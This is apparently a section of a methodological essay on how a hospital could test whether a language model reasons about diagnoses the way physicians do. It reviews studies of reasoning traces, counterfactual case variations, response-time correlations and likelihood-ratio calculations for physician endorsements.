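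Reports of accurate diagnosis can also lead readers to infer that a model reasons the way humans do. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, covers a study of OpenAI's o1-preview that appeared in *Science*. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical information service, physicians who didn't know the source rated lists of possible diagnoses for 76 emergency patients. At the first assessment, the model identified the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0–55.3% for physicians. The title of the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), describes that result better than "humanlike" does, since a model that outperforms physicians must give different answers from theirs on at least some patients.

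### What expert reviews are good at finding

Experts who read traces do find serious faults. *Critique of impure reason*, a survey of research on medical language models, describes faults that clinicians noticed in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on licensing-exam questions. The model fixed on the first symptoms, disregarded findings that contradicted them, left out standard treatments, and misused laboratory values. A physician who spotted such a fault in the trace about the young man could stop a colleague from acting on the error, whether or not the trace reflected the model's computation.

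Experts also seem to be better than automatic checks at noticing a wrong principle. Gull and colleagues hid four faulty templates among those in each branch of engineering, and every expert rejected all four. In a separate test, the researchers took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any numbers. Automatic checks of the arithmetic and answers caught none of these errors, and each of four AI judges caught at most about a third. The two tests used different material, so they don't measure the size of the experts' advantage. The experts also found 178 incorrect steps in responses with correct final answers, and 175 of these were calculation slips.

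Small panels can also be useful for this purpose, because one well-founded objection is enough to show that a trace needs correcting. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians compared 12 pairs of traces and pointed out possible biases in them. Estimating how often physicians would recognise a model's reasoning as their own would take many more physicians and cases.

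### How readers interpret a trace

A reader who finds no errors in a model's reasoning text may still misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 people recruited online. All had degrees, but they weren't recruited as experts in any subject. The reasoning was about school arithmetic problems, so the participants could follow it easily.

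The researchers removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, had the model write a later sentence again, and checked whether its meaning had changed. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to choose the one whose removal changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and no participant scored above 48%. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

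One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The task was to choose the earlier sentence that influenced the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began the later sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gave the length of the sprints.

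The test is limited because a change in the next sentence needn't affect the answer. In the example, the model might have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later and reached the same total. Du and colleagues measured how each step changed the chance of reaching the answer, and found that language models were also bad at picking out the important steps by reading. Levy and colleagues suggest that expertise would not help people do better, since a background in science or technology made no difference in their sample. However, they didn't test physicians on medical traces.

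Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how clear reasoning traces are to readers with how useful they are for training models. The traces were for questions about which events happened at the same time. One hundred people recruited online, again not as experts, each rated one of four kinds of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a trace an algorithm built by extracting the relevant facts.

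Readers preferred the algorithm's traces to DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning. They gave the algorithm's traces 4.86 out of 5 when asked whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, while DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged about 3.4 across the questions on interpretability. But the algorithm's traces didn't record any language model's reasoning, so readers felt that they understood a process that had never taken place. The traces worked much like the control traces in an expert review.

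The order was different when the researchers trained four small models on the traces. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the algorithm's traces were among the least useful. An earlier study by the same group, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), found that training on incorrect traces sometimes worked better than training on correct ones. A trace that helps to train another model may not have helped DeepSeek-R1 find its answer, but the results suggest that a trace's clarity is not a reliable sign of its usefulness to a model.

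Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such readings in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper with no participants of its own. They argue that phrases about reconsidering evidence or revising an assumption encourage people to see the model as a thinker, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. In one earlier study they describe, some participants responded to an explanation that contradicted known medical facts by saying "the model must know something I don't".

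Expertise appears to offer some protection against incorrect AI advice. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which experienced physicians resisted such advice better than laypeople did. But physicians can reject bad advice because they know medicine, and that knowledge helps less when the advice is good and only the explanation of how the model reached it is wrong.

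### How a trace can sound expert without a shared process

Language models learn to predict text, and a lot of medical text consists of experts explaining cases. A model that predicts this text well will say that a rapid onset suggests bacteria when an expert would say so, regardless of what led the model to favour bacteria. These explanations are often reconstructions, like the methods that Paul Johnson's colleague made up for his students, so a physician and a model could explain a meningitis diagnosis in the same way even if neither reached it that way.

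Further training can make the text more convincing. Lack and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning to strengthen patterns of "good responses". If the people or programs judging those responses reward orderly explanations, the model will learn to write them, but its computation needn't become more orderly. Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4o-mini's advantage in their ratings to training for fluent, structured explanations. Its scores for depth of justification stayed above 0.5 even when its diagnosis was wrong.

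A shared format can also make a model's reasoning look more consistent than it is. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), an analysis of 750 traces about published hospital cases, warns that traces can resemble one another for reasons unrelated to clinical reasoning. If a model always summarises the patient, lists possible diagnoses and then rules them out one by one, a physician who reads twenty of its traces may think it used the same careful method each time, when the traces may share only a layout.

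A model that learns by imitating experts could still share their reasoning process. Medical students also learn partly by imitating how their teachers talk about patients, and many come to reason well. To predict what experts would write about a wide range of unusual patients, a model might have to work out some of the same things the experts do. The experiments on hard problems suggest that it may also use the steps it has learned to write.

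For an ordinary patient, a model that imitates physicians' reasoning and one that shares it would probably produce much the same trace and receive much the same endorsement. Even the case of the 78-year-old woman on steroids might not distinguish them if the physician looked only at the trace, because medical texts warn that age and steroids can mask meningitis. A model could repeat that warning word for word and still rule out meningitis because her neck moves freely.

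## Testing the process directly

A physician who reads a correct warning about steroids in a model's trace can't tell whether the model acts on the warning. To find out, a tester can choose cases where a model that uses the physicians' process would behave differently from one that only describes it.

### Why the final decision is a poor test

An experiment on MYCIN shows how much a comparison of treatments can miss about a program's reasoning. Most of MYCIN's rules had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how Clancey and Greg Cooper tested in 1979 whether the exact numbers mattered. They rounded every factor to coarser scales and reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, and the coarsest had two, so 0.8 became 1 and 0.2 became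 0.

| Steps in the scale | Cases in which the list of likely organisms changed | Cases in which the treatment changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even on the coarsest scale, seven of the ten treatments stayed the same. One antibiotic can treat many organisms, so quite different conclusions about the cause can lead to the same prescription. Comparing only the prescriptions would usually have missed the change, while comparing the organism lists would have caught it in nine cases out of ten.

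MYCIN's builders weren't trying to model how physicians think. But a hospital that claims its model thinks as physicians do has to compare the two on something closer to their reasoning than the prescriptions they write.

### Which findings they ask for, and in what order

In *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating A Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, Clancey (1985) evaluated the program NEOMYCIN on its performance, its explanations, the accuracy of its assumptions about human reasoning, and its completeness. These criteria came closer to testing the reasoning process itself. He reported no completed formal experiments, but his methods would work on a language model.

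His main method was to run cases that began with very similar findings but had different correct diagnoses. A program that always pursued meningitis would do well on the meningitis cases and fail on the others.

Clancey also compared NEOMYCIN's procedure with a physician's questions about a 15-year-old girl. The physician knew only that she had had a headache, nausea and vomiting for two weeks, and double vision since the day before she came to hospital. He asked, in order, about weakness, fever, tuberculosis exposure, pneumonia and travel. Clancey matched each question to a step in the program. Weakness on one side would suggest a mass in the brain and fever would suggest an infection, while the last three questions tested for particular chronic infections.

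Clancey did the matching by hand, because his software's attempts weren't nearly as good. This meant he could choose the interpretation that suited his program. He also recognised that different plans can produce the same questions. A physician might ask about fever to test for an infection, or because she asks every patient about it.

The mismatches were more informative. Double vision can be a sign of raised pressure in the brain. The physician drew that conclusion and moved on, while NEOMYCIN at first gathered more evidence. Clancey listed three possible reasons for the physician's decision: he thought the sign was conclusive, he knew of nothing that could count against it, or he was accepting the conclusion provisionally and would return to it if necessary. Clancey expected most researchers to favour the third, but NEOMYCIN couldn't take back a conclusion. Clancey could therefore construct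 cases in which later evidence contradicted an early conclusion, and see whether the program failed where a physician would recover.

Researchers in auditing did similar work. In 1986, Meservy and colleagues compared a program with auditors' verbal protocols. In a thesis on audit judgement, Eric Denna modelled an expert's review of an audit but could not represent the expert's complex reasoning in the model's basic operations. Researchers making such comparisons can detect only the steps they can write down.

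To run such a test on a language model, the hospital would give the model and several physicians only the patient's opening complaint. An assistant with a script would reveal each further finding when someone asked for it. The assistant should also withhold the laboratory results until someone asks for them, since Clancey's physician said that seeing them early would have biased his questions. After each answer, the physicians and the model would list the diagnoses they were considering.

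The hospital could then compare the order of the requests pair by pair. Suppose a physician asks about the neck, then the patient's medication, then her blood pressure, while the model asks about the neck, the blood pressure and then the medication. They agree on the order of two of the three pairs. To interpret that figure, the hospital needs to know how often two physicians agree. Asking physicians to think aloud would add detail, and the hospital would not have to code all of the data by hand. Wurgaft and colleagues collected and analysed think-aloud data on a large scale in 2025.

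Recent evidence suggests that models and people can differ in how they gather information even when they do equally well overall. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the other three do 50% of the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in some rounds, and then has to name the biased button.

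The best strategy is always to press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. If a player's first press, on button A, shows red, the probability that A is biased rises from 25% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5%,

so the player should press A again. A player who always follows this strategy and draws the right conclusion wins 67.8% of games.

The researchers could therefore calculate how much of a player's shortfall came from pressing the wrong buttons and how much from misjudging the results. They compared 46 people, who played 100 games each, with a range of language models. The model figures below are averages for models using extended reasoning.

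| | Lost by pressing the wrong buttons | Lost by misjudging the results | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Models | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 8.0 points |

The totals were close, but people were better at gathering evidence and the language models were better at using it. Guiomar and colleagues also found some evidence of similarity when they fitted a statistical model to the choices. With extended reasoning, the language models moved towards the human pattern, giving early and late evidence more equal weight and being less inclined to press the same button again.

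These people were not specialists, and a button game is much simpler than a diagnosis. But the result is a reason to be cautious about reviews in which the model receives the whole case at once, because a model that interprets lumbar puncture results perfectly might never request the test.

### Which cases they get wrong

Two diagnosticians with the same accuracy may fail on different patients. Suppose the physicians and the model each misdiagnose 20 of 100 cases. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on 15, the same cases are hard for both, and the tester can then check whether they also give the same wrong diagnoses.

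Some older models shared a well-known human weakness. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and a rule of the form "if this, then that", and must choose the two cards that could prove the rule false. People find this hard, but do better when the rule is realistic rather than arbitrary. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports the same advantage for realistic rules in three models, including GPT-3.5. However, two of the larger models did better than chance on arbitrary rules, while even the slower, more careful people did not.

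Shared errors can also disappear when developers release a new model. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reported in 2023 that earlier models made human-like reasoning errors but ChatGPT did not. A hospital would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changed models.

A model and a physician can make the same error because they learned from the same textbooks, as in the earlier example of missed meningitis, so shared errors that no textbook would teach are better evidence that they reason alike. One such error is forgetting a finding from the start of a long case. But a model that never forgets a finding might still combine findings as a physician does, so the absence of this error would be evidence only against a shared memory limit.

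### How long they take

The length of a chain of thought roughly measures how much work a model does on a problem, and researchers have compared it with the time people need. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that problems which take people longer also produce longer chains. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main figures for DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks. Within a task, the correlation between chain length and human response time averaged 0.57. Across tasks, the correlation between average chain length and average response time was 0.97.

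The second correlation is more striking, but it is based on only seven data points. The first is better evidence that the same individual problems are hard for both the model and people. Its square is 0.32, so about a third of the variation in human times is associated with chain length.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the extra text models write on harder problems may not help solve them. They made GPT-OSS-120B write longer or shorter chains of reasoning, or none at all, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. They suggested that models had learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, so a model could write more about a hard problem without needing the extra text to solve it.

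This is good evidence that the model didn't need much of the text. But the length could still reflect something more specific than a general impression of difficulty. Hu and Wang studied additions and subtractions that require carrying a digit. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problems were written in numerals but not in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's chains showed the same pattern. The models wrote more for harder arithmetic than for easier arithmetic in 47 of 48 comparisons. Vankov and colleagues had found little difference between one-digit and two-digit sums, but they used only 12 problems.

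Hu and Wang also tested whether telling a model to put in more effort changed how closely it matched human times. They found no effect, but the effort setting barely changed the length of the chains, so the experiment couldn't show much.

They also describe a result that is more relevant to the physician. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate the traces of larger ones, the small models kept the form of extended reasoning, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. A physician who read both sets of traces might find them equally familiar.

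Length can also mislead because long questions take longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which concerns choosing the best explanation for some facts, the correlation between a question's length and human response time was 0.669. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable:

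*r*ₓᵧ.𝓏 = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)].

Suppose physicians' times and a model's chain lengths correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with the length of the case notes. Controlling for note length, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22, so note length explains most of the apparent match. In the actual study, a clear relationship remained for GPT-OSS-120B after this correction.

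The match between the length of models' reasoning and human effort doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on 50 items made from invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer, but the study found no general correspondence.

Even a strong correlation would not show that people and models reason by the same method. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues argue that people and models both behave rationally by putting more effort into problems that demand more, not that they use the same algorithm. One of the researchers told the McGovern Institute that the model's actual computations probably happen in an abstract form that isn't language. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of decisions about online content, likewise does not claim that people and models use comparable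 internal processes.

A hospital that runs this test should time the physicians from when they finish reading to when they commit to a diagnosis, and should count the tokens in the model's full chain of thought, not in a summary. It should also check whether the extra length improves the model's performance. GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when it chose which button to press in Guiomar and colleagues' game, and 2,000 to 5,000 when it gave its final answer. Yet extended reasoning improved the models' final answers much more than their choice of buttons.

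### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

Most language models resemble people only as a side effect of their training. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments.

Centaur also helped predict how long people took to choose. Under Hick's law, people respond more slowly when more responses are likely, so the researchers used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict nearly four million response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% when they used traditional cognitive models and 75% when they used Llama, an ordinary language model. These percentages include variation attributed to differences between groups in the data, so the ten-point lead over the cognitive models is more informative than the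 87%.

This is a success at prediction, but a system can learn how much people's choices vary without choosing the way they do. Tests outside the familiar experiments have found differences between Centaur and people. Vankov and colleagues cite a memory test in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly, far more than an ordinary person can remember. In Guiomar and colleagues' game, Centaur models performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models and far worse than the human players.

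A medical model trained on thousands of physicians' decisions could likewise predict their diagnoses for ordinary patients very well and fail on unusual ones.

### Change one fact and compare the shifts

A tester can study unusual patients by changing one fact at a time, as in the tests of faithfulness. Here the tester checks whether each change affects the model and the physicians in the same way.

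The tester writes four versions of the case of the 78-year-old woman with confusion and a slight fever. She either takes steroids or doesn't, and her neck is either stiff or moves freely. Physicians and the model rate the likelihood of bacterial meningitis from 0 to 100. The ratings in the table are invented.

| Version of the case | Physicians' average | Model, if it uses the same process | Model, if it gives the neck a fixed weight |
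|---|---|---|---|
| No steroids, stiff neck | 60 | About 60 | 60 |
| No steroids, neck moves freely | 20 | About 20 | 20 |
| Steroids, stiff neck | 65 | About 65 | 65 |
| Steroids, neck moves freely | 50 | About 50 | 25 |

The two processes give the same ratings for three of the four versions. They differ on the last because physicians know that steroids can prevent a stiff neck. For them, finding that the neck moves freely lowers the rating by 40 points if the woman doesn't take steroids and by only 15 if she does. The difference between those shifts is

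*D* = (60 − 20) − (65 − 50) = 25.

For the model that gives the neck a fixed weight, both shifts are 40 and *D* is zero, whatever its trace contains.

Physicians who saw all four versions would guess the purpose of the test, so each should see only one version of any case. With 25 physicians rating each version, the test needs 100 ratings per case, but each physician can rate one version of many different cases. If ratings of the same version have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of *D* is 2 × 20 / √25 = 8, and a true difference of 25 would stand out clearly. Each version should go to the model many times, in a new conversation each time.

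The tester should also change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the day the woman arrived. If changing the day to Tuesday moves the model's rating by 20 points, a 25-point shift for steroids means little. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) shows that the way a choice is presented can affect models. Its nudges included marking one option as the default. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, but GPT-5's low-effort setting cost nearly 30 times as much as its minimal one. The tester should therefore use the setting that the hospital will use with patients.

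If the model's *D* is close to 25, the hospital has good evidence that the model and the physicians use these two findings in a similar way. This holds even if the physicians dislike the traces, because a valid model may not seem credible to its users, as O'Keefe and O'Leary point out. The result doesn't show how the model or the physicians arrive at the adjustment. The model may have learned a narrow rule to give the neck finding less weight when a case mentions steroids, while the physicians understand that a weakened immune response causes less inflammation.

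The tester can separate these explanations by next replacing the steroids with a drug that suppresses the immune system after a transplant. Physicians who reason from the cause should again be less reassured by a neck that moves freely, but a model that follows a rule about the word "steroids" should not. A model that passes this test too may still have learned a wider set of rules, though this becomes less likely with each new kind of patient it handles correctly.

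### Ask physicians to predict the model's answers

If a trace describes a process that the model will use again, reading it should help someone predict what the model does next. The hospital could show physicians the model's traces for 20 cases and ask them to predict its diagnoses for 20 new cases. A second group would see the same 20 cases and diagnoses without the traces.

The second group is necessary because physicians can often predict a good model's answer by working out the right diagnosis. If the model agrees with a physician on 18 of the 20 new cases, she will score 90% by giving her own answers. The new cases should therefore include many on which the model and most physicians disagree. Suppose there are ten of these, and physicians who read the traces correctly predict seven of the model's answers while the others predict three. The first group has then learned something from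 the traces about how the model differs from a physician. If both groups predict three, the traces didn't help, however familiar they seemed.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, ran a related test with models as the readers. They gave five models 100 problems that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. Then they removed any statement of the answer from each chain of thought and gave it to another model in place of its own. Agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%.

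The chains clearly led the models reading them towards particular answers, but not always the right ones. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the problems right with its own chains and 24% with chains from a much smaller model. After another small model was trained further, agreement between the answers of models reading its chains rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy stayed at about 0.30.

Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare also rated some of the chains, and tended to prefer those that produced more agreement between models. This is weak evidence because the study compared only four ways of producing chains, but it suggests that people may like chains because they lead a reader to a conclusion. The readers in this experiment also worked on the same problem the chain was about. Physicians predicting answers to new cases would have to work out the model's general method, which is much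 closer to what an endorsement seems to imply.

Correctly predicting a model's answers wouldn't prove that it reasons the way humans do. A physician could learn from several traces that the model always dismisses meningitis when the neck moves freely, and rightly predict that it will miss the woman's illness. The physician's prediction would rely on a difference between the model's reasoning and her own.

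### Compare internal representations where access allows

A hospital that can run the model itself could check whether the model's internal state changes at the points where physicians change their minds. It can't measure the physicians' internal states in the same way, so it needs a mathematical description of how their judgement changes with each finding.

Guiomar and colleagues tried something similar on GPT-OSS-20B. They estimated from its choices in the button game how it was weighing the evidence, then looked for the same pattern in its activations. In their example game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. With high reasoning effort, the model's internal state began to move away from C in round 12 and settled near A from round 14. With low effort, it stayed near C throughout, as they had predicted from its choices.

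The researchers describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't alter the internal state to see whether the choice changed. The detailed comparison also covers just one game.

For the woman on steroids, the tester would reveal the findings one at a time and measure how strongly the model's activations represented meningitis after each. If the model weighed the neck finding as physicians do, this representation should weaken only slightly when the tester revealed that her neck moves freely. If the tester then artificially strengthened the representation, the model should become more likely to request a lumbar puncture. Both results would support the idea that the model and physicians share an intermediate conclusion, but the model could still have reached it by operations that no physician uses.

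## Calculating how much an endorsement is worth as evidence

A hospital may have a physician's endorsement of a model's trace but no direct test of how the model reached its answer. The endorsement's value as evidence depends partly on how often physicians would also endorse traces from a model that reached its answers in some other way.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Physicians face the same problem with laboratory tests. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. By Bayes' rule,

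odds after a result = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men with the disease and 7% of men without it. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.72 / 0.07, or about 10. If an 80-year-old man's probability of having the cancer was 80% before the test, a positive result raises it to about 98%. If a 25-year-old's was 0.5%, the same result raises it only to about 5%.

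We can treat an endorsement the same way. Suppose the claim is that a model uses a patient's findings the way most infectious-disease specialists do, and the alternative is that it works differently but writes fluent, medically correct traces. The figures here are invented. Physicians endorse 90% of traces if the claim is true and 75% if the alternative is, so an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. If the hospital gave the claim a probability of 20% beforehand, an endorsement raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.30 and the probability to about 23%.

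Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models, 200 reason as specialists do and 800 don't. If a physician reads one trace from each, she endorses 180 of the 200 and 600 of the 800. Of the 780 models she endorses, 180, or 23%, reason as specialists do.

This 23% is easy to confuse with the 90% probability of an endorsement if the model reasons as specialists do. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against a closely related mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy.

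In the hospital's case, a refusal is stronger evidence than an endorsement because physicians endorse most traces whether or not the claim is true. They refuse 10% of traces if the claim is true and 25% if it isn't, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4, and the probability falls from 20% to about 9%. Five independent endorsements would roughly cancel one refusal, since 1.2⁵ × 0.4 is about 1. If physicians endorsed only 30% of traces from matching models and 10% of the others, an endorsement would be the stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3.

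### What a panel adds

Now suppose ten physicians read the trace and all endorse it. The ratios multiply if the verdicts are independent, meaning that once we know what kind of model wrote the trace, knowing one physician's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. The combined ratio is then 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the probability rises from 20% to about 61%.

If two of the ten refuse, the combined ratio is 1.2⁸ × 0.4², or about 0.69, and the probability falls to about 15%. Here, even an 80% approval rate is evidence against the claim, because it is closer to the 75% expected from the wrong kind of model than to the 90% expected from the right kind.

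Physicians who learned from similar textbooks and teachers are unlikely to judge independently. In the extreme case, whatever leads one to endorse a trace leads all ten to endorse it. The nine extra endorsements then add no evidence, and the probability stays at 23%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this problem in a panel of nine language models. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly

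*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

People may do better, since Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same material were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, although the estimate treats the people as interchangeable. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, a study of breast-cancer screening, found that pooling radiologists' readings improved accuracy. According to the study, pooling filters out errors when they are fairly rare and not perfectly correlated. But in the example here, physicians wrongly endorse 75% of traces from the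 other kind of model, so a majority vote would usually repeat their errors.

More varied judges help only if their errors differ. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 language model configurations checking e-commerce labels provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference between the two, and the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. A hospital therefore can't assume that physicians from different medical schools will make different mistakes.

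### A rough correction and its limits

The hospital can estimate the correlation between physicians' judgments from traces whose origin it knows. Suppose ten physicians read the same set of traces from a model that doesn't reason the way humans do, and endorse 75% of them on average. If they judged independently, the share of physicians endorsing each trace would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 27 points, the variance is about four times as large. The ten physicians then count as 10 / 4 = 2.5 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of one-third.

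Using 2.5 votes instead of ten gives a combined ratio of 1.2²·⁵, or about 1.6, and a probability of about 28%. Recruiting more physicians would hardly help, because with a correlation of one-third, no panel can be worth more than three votes. Even a thousand unanimous endorsements would leave the probability at about 30%.

The hospital should estimate the correlation separately for traces from each kind of process. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that mixing items with different true states can make a real difference in acceptance rates look like correlation. If the traces were pooled, physicians who correctly endorsed one kind and refused the other would appear to be copying one another.

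Even then, the correction is only approximate. The formula assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated, and it was not designed for raising likelihood ratios to a power. It can also miss how judges come to agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. If one line-up in 10,000 is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Ten witnesses are so unlikely to agree in a fair line-up that their agreement starts to suggest a biased one.

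Traces could have a similar effect. Suppose half of all traces, from either kind of model, follow the textbook so closely that every physician endorses them. Physicians judge the rest independently, endorsing 80% of those from matching models and 50% of those from other models. The overall rates are still 90% and 75%, and the correlation for traces from the other models is still one-third. But the probability that all ten physicians endorse a trace is now 55% for a matching model and 50% for any other model, a ratio of only 1.1. Ten endorsements therefore raise the hospital's 20% to about 22%, not 28%, which is a smaller increase than one endorsement would produce.

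A different kind of evidence can raise the probability more than endorsements from additional physicians. Suppose a tester changes the details about a patient's steroid use and stiff neck, and a model that uses findings as specialists do has an 80% chance of passing, while a model that doesn't has an 8% chance. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the probability that the model uses findings as specialists do from 20% to 71%. An independent endorsement would then raise it to 75%.

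### The ratio in the PARRY tests

Colby's tests of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, provide real figures for a similar calculation. When psychiatrists had to say which of two interviews was with a machine, 20 of 41 (49%) mistook PARRY for the patient, and 35 of 69 (51%) mistook a version that replied at random. The likelihood ratio for Colby's theory of paranoia over random replies is therefore about 0.96.

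With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.65 to 1.4. Even a ratio of 1.4 would raise a 20% probability only to 26%.

These tests measured whether psychiatrists could distinguish a program from a patient. Nobody asked them whether PARRY thought as they did, so the tests bear on endorsement only by analogy. Each psychiatrist also had to pick one of two transcripts, whereas a physician can endorse every trace she reads. Physicians would probably reject a trace made of random sentences, so endorsement may rule out a very crude process better than asking which transcript came from a machine. It is harder to rule out a model that writes good medicine for the wrong reasons.

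### Estimating how often physicians endorse the wrong process

An ordinary review leaves out the 75% figure in the example. A hospital can estimate it with control traces, such as the fluent ones attached to the one-rule program, which looks only for a stiff neck. If physicians endorse 45 of 60 such traces, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. If the other rate stays at 90%, the likelihood ratio could be from about 1.1 to 1.4. The real uncertainty is greater if the same few physicians gave all 60 verdicts.

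Traces of human specialists' reasoning can provide a rough estimate of the 90%. The estimate is rough because specialists reason differently from one another, and because a model that reasons as they do might still write less convincingly than a person.

Forensic scientists have had a similar dispute about missing error rates. PCAST (2017), a council of scientists that advised the US president, reviewed methods such as comparing hairs under a microscope. A committee of forensic specialists acknowledged that nobody knew the error rate for hair comparison, but denied that this made the discipline less scientific. PCAST replied that the lack of evidence about false positives was the central issue.

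The choice of controls can greatly change the result. PCAST found that firearms studies that always included the correct gun among the options had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive results by more than 100-fold. A hospital would make a similar mistake if its only controls contained obvious medical errors. If physicians endorsed 30% of those controls, the ratio would appear to be 3, although they might still endorse 75% of fluent traces from the one-rule program. In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) advises experts to choose alternatives for their relevance to the case, not to maximise the ratio.

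ENFSI also recommends estimating the probabilities before the examination and checking how much the ratio changes under different estimates. A small trial with control traces would let a hospital do both. If physicians endorsed 90% of the human traces and 89% of the one-rule traces, neither an endorsement nor a refusal would be much evidence either way. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to warn clients when the ratio would be close to 1 whatever the result, because the method may not be able to address the question.

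### Agreement among experts

Agreement among physicians measures how consistent their verdicts are (reliability), but not whether those verdicts are right about the AI's reasoning process (validity).

Raw agreement can overstate even reliability, because some agreement occurs by chance. In the example from O'Keefe and O'Leary, 65% agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of only 0.32.

Chance agreement is a bigger problem when physicians endorse nearly everything. Two physicians who each endorsed 90% of traces at random would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

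Physicians' verdicts can have a perfect kappa and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose every physician endorses a trace if it mentions the fever, stiff neck, rapid onset and drowsiness, and rejects it otherwise. The physicians will always agree, but if 75% of traces mention all four regardless of the process that produced them, the verdicts will contain no information about that process. Ten such physicians also provide no more evidence than one. If kappa is near zero on a mixture of traces from processes that match human reasoning and processes that don't, the verdicts probably don't depend much on the process either.

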